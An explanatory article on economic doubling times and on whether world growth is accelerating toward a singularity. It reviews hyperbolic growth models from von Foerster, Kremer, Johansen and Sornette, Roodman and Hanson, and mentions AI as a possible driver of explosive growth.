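# How fast the economy doubles, and whether its growth is accelerating towards a singularity

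## How long does the economy take to double?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually state it as a percentage per year, but the same information is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. The world economy took hundreds of years to double before about 1700 and now doubles within a generation. Some economists and AI researchers argue that advanced AI could cut the doubling time to a few years or less. Others expect growth to continue at about its present pace or to slow down.

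### Measuring output

The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP). The World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* defines it as the value that all producers resident in a country add, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. GDP makes no deduction for worn-out equipment or depleted natural resources. Gross world product (GWP) is the same quantity for the whole planet.

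Output per person is roughly average income, because the money buyers spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income. Davidson (2021) writes GWP as world population times average income in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. GWP can double because population doubles, because average income doubles, or through a mixture of the two. When the changes are small, the growth rates of population and average income add up to roughly the growth rate of output. The United States economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, of which about 1.5 points came from higher output per person and 0.6 from a larger population.

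These figures are for real output, which leaves out the effect of rising prices. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), part of its April forecasts, puts the dollar value of world output at $132.7 trillion in 2018 and $210.3 trillion in 2025, a rise of 59%. Real output grew by only 23% over the same seven years. A doubling time calculated from the dollar totals would be a little over ten years, less than half the doubling time for real output.

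If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% growth, g is 0.03 and T is 0.693 / 0.0296, or 23.4 years. When g is small, ln(1 + g) is almost equal to g, so dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. This "rule of 70" gives 35 years at 2% growth, which is almost exactly right. It is less accurate at high rates, giving 2.3 years for 30% growth when the correct answer is 2.6.

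The formula is accurate only if the growth rate stays constant, so using a single year's rate can mislead badly. World output shrank by 2.7% in 2020, during the pandemic, and at that rate it would never double. In 2021 it grew by 6.7%, which would double it in under 11 years, but much of that growth was recovery from the previous year's fall. It is safer to use the average growth rate over a decade or more.

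### Does the economy double every 40 years?

A common rule of thumb is that the economy doubles every 40 years, which implies growth of about 1.75% a year. Whether the rule holds depends on which economy it refers to, and on whether it describes total output or output per person.

A constant doubling time fits American output per person well. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) puts its average growth at 1.7% a year since 1820, which doubles it every 41 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a rounder figure of 2% a year over the past 150 years, for a doubling time of 35 years. The difference compounds, so that over 205 years, growth of 1.7% doubles income five times, multiplying it by about 32, while growth of 2% multiplies it by about 58.

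The world economy as a whole doubles in less than 40 years. Davidson estimates that gross world product has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. The most recent full doubling took only 19 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 prices, twice its level in 2000. Growth over that period averaged 3.7% a year, partly because countries such as China were catching up with richer ones.

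The table below applies the formula to recent IMF figures. The averages compound the yearly rates in the IMF's April tables, including its separate table of output per person. The figures for total output in 2026 and for the world total in 2025 come from the newer October forecast, as reported in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The doubling times for the averages come from unrounded rates.

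| Measure | Average, 2008–2025 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, total output | 3.2% (22 years) | 3.5% (20 years) | 3.1% (23 years) |
| World, output per person | 1.9% (37 years) | 2.5% (28 years) | 2.7% (26 years) |
| United States, total output | 2.0% (35 years) | 2.1% (33 years) | 2.3% (30 years) |
| United States, output per person | 1.3% (55 years) | 1.5% (47 years) | 2.0% (35 years) |

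The 2.7% figure for growth in world output per person in 2026 looks doubtful. If total output grows by 3.1%, it implies that world population will grow by only about 0.4%, less than half the rate that the 2025 figures imply. Population growth does not halve in a year, so the 2.7% probably reflects a change in the set of countries used to calculate it.

The 55-year doubling time for American output per person also needs some care, because the averaging period starts with the 2008 financial crisis. From 2018 to 2025, output per person grew by 1.8% a year, which gives a doubling time of 38 years. The latest quarterly figure in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) is also 1.8%. The IMF expects growth in total American output to slow to the same rate by 2031. At that rate, total output would double in 39 years.

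The World Bank (2026) puts global growth lower than the IMF's headline figures do, at 2.9% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026. Most of the difference arises because the World Bank adds countries together at market exchange rates, whereas the IMF's headline figures use purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price everywhere and so gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries such as India. At market exchange rates, the IMF's figures for the two years are 2.9% and 2.6%, almost the same as the World Bank's. With either method, the world economy doubles in well under 40 years. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) forecast average growth of 2.5% over the 2020s, the slowest decade since the 1960s. Even at that rate, the economy would double in 28 years.

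The 40-year doubling rule could come to fit the world economy later. Roodman describes a conventional expectation that GWP growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth fades and poorer countries have less catching up left to do. If population stopped growing and output per person everywhere rose at the long-run American rate, world output would double about every 40 years. For now, applying the rule to GWP understates growth by a wide margin. Over a century, output grows a little under 6-fold at 1.75% a year and 19-fold at 3%.

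### Constant and accelerating growth

A doubling time describes the present pace. The dispute about AI is mostly over what happens to that pace as the economy gets larger, and a single equation covers the main possibilities:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Y is output, t is time in years, and dY/dt is the speed at which output rises, in dollars per year for each year that passes. The constant a sets the general pace. B is the feedback exponent, and its role is clearer after dividing both sides by Y, which turns the left side into the growth rate, g:

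g = aY^B

If B is zero, the economy grows at rate a, whatever its size. This is exponential growth, and its doubling time is constant. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is superexponential growth, and it is called "hyperbolic growth" here because the equation produces a hyperbola. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy expands. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the growth rate doubles if B is 1 and rises by a factor of 1.46 if B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate from GWP figures going back to 10,000 BCE.

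To see what B measures, suppose a wall divides an economy into equal halves that can no longer trade or share ideas. If the economy was growing exponentially, each half keeps growing at the old rate, because the rate doesn't depend on size. With B at 1, each half would grow only half as fast as the whole did. A positive B therefore means that the parts of an economy gain from being connected, for instance because an invention made in one place is useful everywhere. Roodman traces this reasoning to a 1960 article on world population by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues.

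Hyperbolic growth has a property that exponential growth lacks: the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the date, look at how the growth rate itself changes. Because g equals aY^B, a 1% rise in output raises g by B%. Output is rising at the rate g, so g must be rising at the rate B × g, which in symbols is dg/dt = Bg². The reciprocal, 1/g, then changes at a constant speed:

d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) × dg/dt = −B

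So 1/g starts from its present value and loses B every year. When it hits zero, the growth rate is infinite. The time left is therefore

1 / (B × current growth rate).

If B = 1 and the economy grows at 3% a year today, the time left is 1/0.03, or 33.3 years. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Each takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes 33.3 years in total. The next table compares this path with an economy that grows at a constant 3%, with output starting at 1 in both.

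| Years from the start | Growth rate with B = 1 | Output with B = 1 | Output at a constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 16.7 | 6% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 25.0 | 12% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 29.2 | 24% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 31.3 | 48% | 16 | 2.5 |
| 33.3 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart at first. After five years, output is 1.18 on the hyperbolic path and 1.16 on the exponential one, a gap that one mild recession could hide. A few years of growth figures, whether ordinary or good, are therefore weak evidence on whether growth is accelerating.

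The date when the curve reaches infinity is also very sensitive to B. If growth starts at the same 3% but B is Roodman's 0.55 instead of 1, the first three doublings take about 19, 13 and 9 years, and the curve reaches infinity after 61 years. If B is 0.1, it takes 333 years, and for several decades the economy would look much like one with a fixed doubling time.

Doubling times can keep shrinking without output becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, gives the example of a growth rate that rises in proportion to the logarithm of size. Each doubling then adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate. Such an economy might grow at about 3% during one doubling, then 6%, 9% and 12% during the next three, so the doublings would take roughly 23, 12, 8 and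 6 years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit, so an infinite number of these doublings would take infinitely long. Output follows a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially) and stays finite at every date. Ord's general test is to add up the time the economy needs for each small gain in size as it grows without limit. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if that total is finite.

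### Explosive growth and singularities

Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At that pace the world economy doubles every 2.6 years. Davidson illustrates this with electrification in Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950. In an economy changing ten times as fast, it would have taken 7 years.

The definition of explosive growth depends only on the growth rate, so an economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would be explosive even though its growth was exponential. Conversely, growth can accelerate for thousands of years at rates far below 1% without being explosive. On the B = 1 path in the table, growth reaches 30% after 30 years, when output is ten times its starting level and the singularity is 3.3 years away.

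The definition also covers the whole world, which matters because small countries have grown by more than 30% in a year before. Guyana, which began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, grew by 63.3% in 2022 and 43.8% in 2024, and its output rose more than fivefold between 2019 and 2024. The IMF expects its growth to fall to 1.1% by 2031. Guyana could grow this fast because it sold oil to a much larger economy and bought equipment and expertise from it, which the world as a whole cannot do.

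In mathematics, a singularity is the point at which a quantity in an equation goes to infinity, such as year 33.3 in the example. Futurists borrowed the word for various turning points in the history of technology, often with what Ord calls "an almost mystical undertone". Writers on growth sometimes also use "economic singularity" loosely, to mean a period of extremely fast and rising growth. Double exponential growth would be enough to produce this kind of singularity, even though no quantity would become infinite.

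Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Exponential curves have a milder form of the same weakness. A population of animals may grow exponentially until crowding slows it and the curve flattens into an S. A hyperbola can likewise describe a stretch of history well until growth meets some limit, such as the time that each round of feedback takes. If output must pass through new research and new factories before it can raise growth again, and no round can be shorter than, say, a month, then only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Growth could still be superexponential, but it could not reach infinity.

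One such date came from von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates and, apparently as a joke, predicted infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population stopped following the curve long before then. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

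## Has growth sped up over the whole of human history?

Economic growth has sped up over thousands of years. In the series Roodman assembled, gross world product took about 6,000 years to double from its level in 10,000 BCE, about 1,100 years from 1 CE, about 260 years from 1500, and 15 years from 1950. The early figures are rough estimates, but growth could hardly have been constant even if they contain large errors. If output had always grown by 3% a year, the whole world would have produced only about one dollar's worth of goods in the year 939.

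It is less clear whether a single equation can describe this acceleration. Several researchers have fitted one, starting with von Foerster and colleagues in 1960. Their curves match the past surprisingly well, and they all reach infinity in the twenty-first century if extended.

### Infinite population on Friday the 13th

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot guessed that a larger human population might grow faster than a small one. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding slows them down, because each extra fly competes for the same food. People, however, can communicate, join forces and copy each other's techniques. The paper uses the equation introduced earlier for output, with population N in place of Y and a positive B.

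They gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copies of others. The curve that came closest to these estimates had a B of 1.01 and reached infinity at 2026.87. In its solved form it is very simple:

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

With 66 years left, the curve gives a population of about 2.8 billion. Its annual growth rate is 99% divided by the years left, which is 1.5% at that point. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only 7%.

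The 0.87 in 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, which allowed the joke about Friday 13 November 2026. The stated error was plus or minus 5.5 years. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect infinite population and was using the equation to attract attention. The article's serious purpose was to argue for birth control. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that technology would go on feeding everybody, as it had for 2,000 years, so our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate roughly in half.

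The error range runs until 2032, but it covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, not the possibility that population would stop following the curve, as it did. The table compares the equation with the population figures in Roodman's data.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
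| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 6.9 billion | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 24.8 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.4% | 1.1% |

For three decades the forecast looked too low. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. (On the figures in the table, the forecast overtook population in 1993.) Yet the growth rate had peaked in 1968. Anyone who checked only the level of population would have missed the slowdown for a quarter of a century, because the very fast growth of the 1960s had pushed population above the forecast and the gap took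 decades to close.

To test their equation, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using it with the evidence of the time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But as the errors shrank, the time left was shrinking too. For both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, the error would have been about a quarter of the time remaining. All three predictions would have been converging on the date the curve gave in 1960, which was wrong. The curve also fails when extended far enough into the past, where it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

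### Do larger populations grow faster?

The slowdown after 1968 does not show that von Foerster and colleagues were wrong about earlier centuries. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave their idea an economic explanation and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, set out Kremer's model in three equations. Here L is population, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant that describes how easily people find new ideas:

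Y = (AL)^(1−α)

Y/L = a fixed subsistence level

dA/dt = cLA

The first equation gives how much people can produce. Since α lies between zero and one, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output, because they have to share the same land. The second holds average income at subsistence, on the assumption that for most of history people turned any extra food into extra children. In the third, technology improves at a rate proportional to population, because more people have more ideas and everybody can use them.

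To see how these combine, suppose that technology improves by 1%. Output per person would rise above subsistence, so population grows until crowding brings it back down. The increase needed is (1−α)/α per cent, or 2% if α is one third. Since technology itself grows at the rate cL, population must grow at the rate

((1−α)/α) × cL

The growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with B equal to exactly 1. If population were fixed, technology would grow only exponentially. Growth accelerates because better technology feeds more people, who then improve technology faster.

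Kremer tested this by comparing the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the earlier date. The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for the data up to 1960.

A second test used regions instead of dates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest in the region with the most people. Johansen and Sornette note that this agrees with the historical record. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas when contact resumed, the Americas were ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania.

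The regional comparison has an advantage over any curve fitted to the world total. Many things rise over time, so population and its growth rate could be correlated across the centuries for other reasons. The regions were all observed at about the same date, and their population sizes depended partly on how much land remained above sea level. But there are only four regions, and they differed in many other ways, including their crops and animals. Roodman considered fitting a growth curve to each region separately, which would have been a stronger test, but found the series for the Americas before European contact too short and uncertain. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that fitting it alone would change little.

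### Output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists who also studied market crashes, looked for the same pattern in a wider set of data. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world GDP for the same period, and several share indices. The longest series of share prices was the Dow Jones index of American shares, which a research foundation had extended back to 1790.

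In every series, growth was faster than exponential. The date of the singularity was harder to find. When Johansen and Sornette fixed it at 2030, 2040 or 2050, their model captured the acceleration in population each time. When they estimated the date from the data, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for another American index, the S&P, but they described these dates as unreliable.

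To narrow the range, they added waves to the curve, each shorter than the last by a constant ratio, so that the waves bunch together as the singularity approaches. Similar patterns occur when materials crack under stress. The best-fitting date was then 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. They refitted the population curve after removing or adding a few points at either end, and settled on 2052 ± 10 years.

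That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The wavy curve had seven quantities to estimate, and the population series had few points to estimate them from. The ± 10 leaves out one of the eight versions of the series, which stopped in 1970 and gave clearly different results. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the possible fits because some of the fitted values lay outside limits set partly from earlier work on crashes. They also fitted the curve to the logarithms of GDP and share prices but to the plain number of people, so the fits do not describe the same kind of growth. Taking logarithms does not remove inflation, although they reported that subtracting an average of 4% a year left the overall pattern intact.

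Their Dow curve forecast an index of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600 and 2025 at about 48,000. It had risen a great deal from 11,000 in early 2000, but much more slowly than the curve.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their predicted singularity. They argued that friction and the limits of a finite planet smooth out any real singularity, so growth would begin to slow before then. The 80-year gap was only 4% of the 2,000 years they had studied. On this reading, the singularity marks a change to a new regime, which might be a severe recession, a stable society or a fresh burst of growth after settling other planets. This is a reasonable way to treat an infinity in an equation, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since both continued acceleration and a slowdown would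 count in its favour.

### Roodman's random growth process

Roodman's study is the most careful of the group. He began it to compare the usual expectation of steady or slowing growth with an "outside view" based on how often growth has changed in the past. The paper dates from June 2020, and the 2026 working paper version still uses data only up to 2019.

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a standard estimate of subsistence income in 1990 prices. That makes gross world product $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. Roodman prefers output to population because it seems a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. The starting date leaves out the period before language, when a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who invented it.

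Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated any distance from it as error. But history does not return to a smooth curve after a shock. If a plague kills a third of the population, everything that follows starts from a smaller base. Roodman therefore borrowed a method from the mathematics of share prices and modelled output as a process that random events keep pushing off course:

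change in Y per year = sY^(1+B) + δY + random shocks

The first term represents people reinvesting some of their output in whatever makes them productive, which accelerates growth. The second represents the decay of that productive capacity at a constant rate δ, as when people forget techniques. The random shocks can be positive or negative, and they get larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose their exact form partly to keep the equation solvable, and warns that this choice may misstate how random history has been.

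Each run of such a process produces a different history. Among 20 simulated histories starting from $1.6 billion, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE. Roodman suggests imagining that, in the early case, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and later discoveries snowballed from there.

Roodman fitted the process by finding the values of B, s, δ and the size of the shocks that made the actual figures most probable, calculating each figure's probability from the one before it. This gave the B of 0.55 mentioned earlier, with a standard error of 0.05. A statistical test firmly rejected the alternative without B's term, in which growth is exponential. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories.

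Starting from output in 2019, the chance that Roodman's process never explodes to infinity is about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion merely possible. The median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

That range assumes that the equation is right and that the preferred data are the ones to use. Other reasonable choices move the median:

| Data used | B | Median year of explosion |
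|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

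The prediction in the last row has already failed. The row above it is more revealing, because it uses the preferred series and method but stops the data 19 years earlier. With data up to 2000, the calculation puts the explosion 31 years away, in 2031. Extending the data to 2019 delays the predicted explosion by 16 years, to 2047, which was then 28 years away.

The process also works much less well for other measures. Fitted to population alone, it gives a median explosion date of 2175, because the data include the fall in birth rates. For output per person, it fits so badly that the median simulated history, starting in 10,000 BCE, explodes before 6500 BCE. Roodman expected some trouble here, because income per person depends on how population and technology interact, which a process with one variable cannot capture. But the poor fit matters for the forecast. Until about 1800, world output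 grew mostly through population growth, so much of the acceleration in the series comes from a source that has since weakened.

### What the curve implies for 2019

Roodman's estimates can be turned into a growth rate for any level of output. Leaving out the shocks and dividing the equation by Y gives

g = sY^B + δ

With Y in billions of 1990 dollars, the fitted values are s = 0.000147, B = 0.552 and δ = −0.00003. Output in 2019 was 73,640, and 73,640^0.552 is 486, so the fitted growth rate is 0.000147 × 486 − 0.00003 = 0.071, or 7.1% a year. Actual output grew by 2.9% between 2018 and 2019.

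The formula for the time left, 1/(B × growth rate), gives a rough check on the 2047 date. An explosion 28 years after 2019 requires a growth rate of 1/(0.552 × 28), or 6.5%. The random shocks account for the difference from 7.1%. At the actual rate of 2.9%, with the same B, the explosion would come 62 years after 2019, in about 2081. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth first more than doubling to get back to the curve.

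The same calculation for earlier periods shows where the curve diverges from the historical record. The right-hand column uses output at the start of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth rate from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | 1.7% |
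| 1960–1970 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

From 1700 until about 1980 the economy grew faster than the equation implies, and in the late nineteenth century it grew three times as fast. Since then it has grown more slowly than the equation implies, by a widening margin. The equation implies 3% growth for an economy of about $15 trillion, the size the world economy reached in the early 1970s. Under the equation, growth should have kept rising as output expanded, but it has not.

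Roodman found the same problem with a stricter test. For each date from 1600 onwards, he fitted the process only to earlier data, then compared actual output with thousands of paths simulated from the previous figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than in over 90% of them, even though by then the fit included the early industrial revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

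If the model were right, the 14 points in this test would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100%, each unrelated to the one before. Three very high values in a row, followed later by four low ones, suggest that something lasting changed in the nineteenth century and again in the late twentieth. Some researchers therefore describe the growth record as a few separate jumps.

### What a good fit says about the future

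For most of history growth was far slower than 2% or 3% a year, and it rose as the economy expanded, so those rates are not the natural condition of human economies. Evidence from the isolated regions, though there are few of them, suggests that population size was one of the causes of the rise. Constant growth is the exception that needs explaining, and Roodman argues that standard economic theory does not explain it very well.

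In the usual growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, output depends on labour, capital and technology. People reinvest part of their output in capital, but technology improves at a fixed rate that the model takes as given. This assumption keeps growth steady. Roodman drops it in an example economy that starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Suppose that over a generation people invest enough to double every input. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation people have four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. That triples every input, so output grows ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold.

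Some theory supports the accelerating curve. It shows that growth accelerates if people can turn output into more of every important input, but the curve's fit to the data shows only that this has been roughly true on average since 10,000 BCE. Neither shows that it is true now. For a long time, population was the input that responded most clearly to extra output, but now people in richer countries tend to have fewer children.

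A close fit to a long series can hide such a change. Roodman's chart puts equal distances between 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047, and between outputs of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. On these scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. A half-century in which growth stops accelerating looks just as small, even though it is the most relevant part of the record for forecasting the next few decades. Von Foerster's curve fit 2,000 years of data very well, but its central assumption failed within eight years.

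Roodman does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast. The recent slowdown might be permanent or might be "a century-scale pause", and some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. If the old pattern resumes, Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause, because it could supply the kind of input that population once did. Roodman's stronger conclusion is that an economy in which everything feeds back on everything else is unstable, and can either take off or collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up and that renew slowly. Output took off about a thousand years earlier than without them, then fell almost to zero as the resources ran out.

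## Is the historical record one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?

In Roodman's model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are periods of good luck on a single curve. The same figures can also describe an economy that grew at a steady rate for thousands of years at a time and changed pace only two or three times. The two histories are hard to tell apart in broad outline, but they lead to different expectations for this century.

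### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), modelled world output as a sequence of phases, each with its own fixed doubling time. He used DeLong's output series but replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

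In the simplest version, total output is the sum of several parts that each grow exponentially. Suppose a new way of producing things accounts for a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 10 years, while everything else barely grows. For decades it is too small to notice in the total. After 100 years it is as large as everything else combined, and soon afterwards the whole economy grows almost as fast as the new part.

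A plain sum makes such changes abrupt, but the industrial revolution was gradual. To fit it, Hanson had to add a fourth part, with a 58-year doubling time, that matched no obvious way of life. His preferred version has only three phases and joins them with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old phase would produce, y is what the new one would produce, and a sets how sharply one gives way to the other. If a is 1, C is the plain sum. If a is very large, C is simply the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. The growth rate of C is an average of the growth rates of x and y, in which y has the weight

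w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When a is close to zero, this weight rises very slowly. Hanson estimates that a is 0.094 for industry, so even when y is 1,000 times as large as x, y has only two thirds of the weight. For farming, he estimates that a is 2.4. With these values, farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, or 68 of industry's doubling times. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

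| Phase | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous phase | Growth in output due to the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 145-fold | over 590-fold |

Output grew 480-fold in the hunting era before the growth rate rose 250-fold, and 190-fold in the farming era before the growth rate rose another 145-fold. A hyperbola with B at about 0.9 would have produced the same acceleration on average. This is why AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* could treat DeLong's data as a single pattern, in which the growth rate rises roughly in line with the size of the economy. The single-curve and separate-jumps interpretations differ on what happened between the jumps.

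Hanson's three-phase formula missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, missed by 10%. But the three-phase formula has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three, so a closer fit was almost guaranteed.

The 6.3-year doubling time means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson explains this by arguing that the change to industry is only half complete. His formula therefore implies that growth is still climbing, and puts it at about 5.7% in 2020. Part of that comes from the data, because DeLong (1998) multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year over two centuries. Without it, the formula still gives about 5%, while actual growth averaged 3.2% from 2008 to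 2025. Hanson's preferred model has therefore overestimated recent growth, as Roodman's has.

### Forecasting from two transitions

Hanson then asked what a fourth phase would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the past speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Econlib (2008), gives a wider range. Growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and an economy that doubles in about 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Starting from 15 years, those speed-ups give three weeks to three months. A doubling time of a week to a month fits a starting point of about six years, a rate of growth the world has not reached.

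The date of the next phase is even less certain. It would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if output had grown as much under industry as it did under hunting or farming. Hanson got 2067 or 2075 by counting how many times the dominant part itself doubled, which puts the date eight or nine doublings of 6.3 years after 2020. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson instead got about 2150 by extending the rise in the share of resources that people reinvest until it approached 100%.

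Two transitions are very little to go on. Hanson states the speed-ups as doublings of the growth rate, 7.9 for farming and 7.2 for industry. If these are random draws from a bell curve, the range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time is

7.55 ± 12.7 × 0.49 × √(1 + 1/2)

where 7.55 is the average of the two values, 0.49 is their standard deviation, and 12.7 is the multiplier for a sample of two. The result runs from −0.2 to 15.3 doublings. The next phase could then have a doubling time of anything from seven years, slightly slower than the industrial phase, to an hour and a half.

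Hanson narrows the range by adding an earlier transition, from the evolution of larger animal brains to the spread of human hunters, in which the growth rate doubled 7.3 times. With three values, the same calculation gives a doubling time between about four days and seven weeks. But this compares brain growth with economic growth, and Hanson concedes that brain growth is not obviously growth in output.

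The number of transitions also depends on the formula. The plain sum, with its unexplained 58-year phase, fits almost as well and gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's series. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth and that industry would not become dominant until 2060. In a revised abstract, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster phase within the next century.

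### Where the early figures come from

Both readings depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found the quality of all the long-run estimates "surprisingly poor". Geneticists can date mutations, and archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, but neither method yet gives reliable totals for the whole world. Researchers mostly make educated guesses, often by adjusting other researchers' estimates.

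Many of those guesses come from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer used it, as did the economic historian Angus Maddison and the compilers of HYDE, a widely used historical database, so several series that agree about the year 1 may rest on a single guess. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates from decades earlier. For the period before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the population density of gorillas today.

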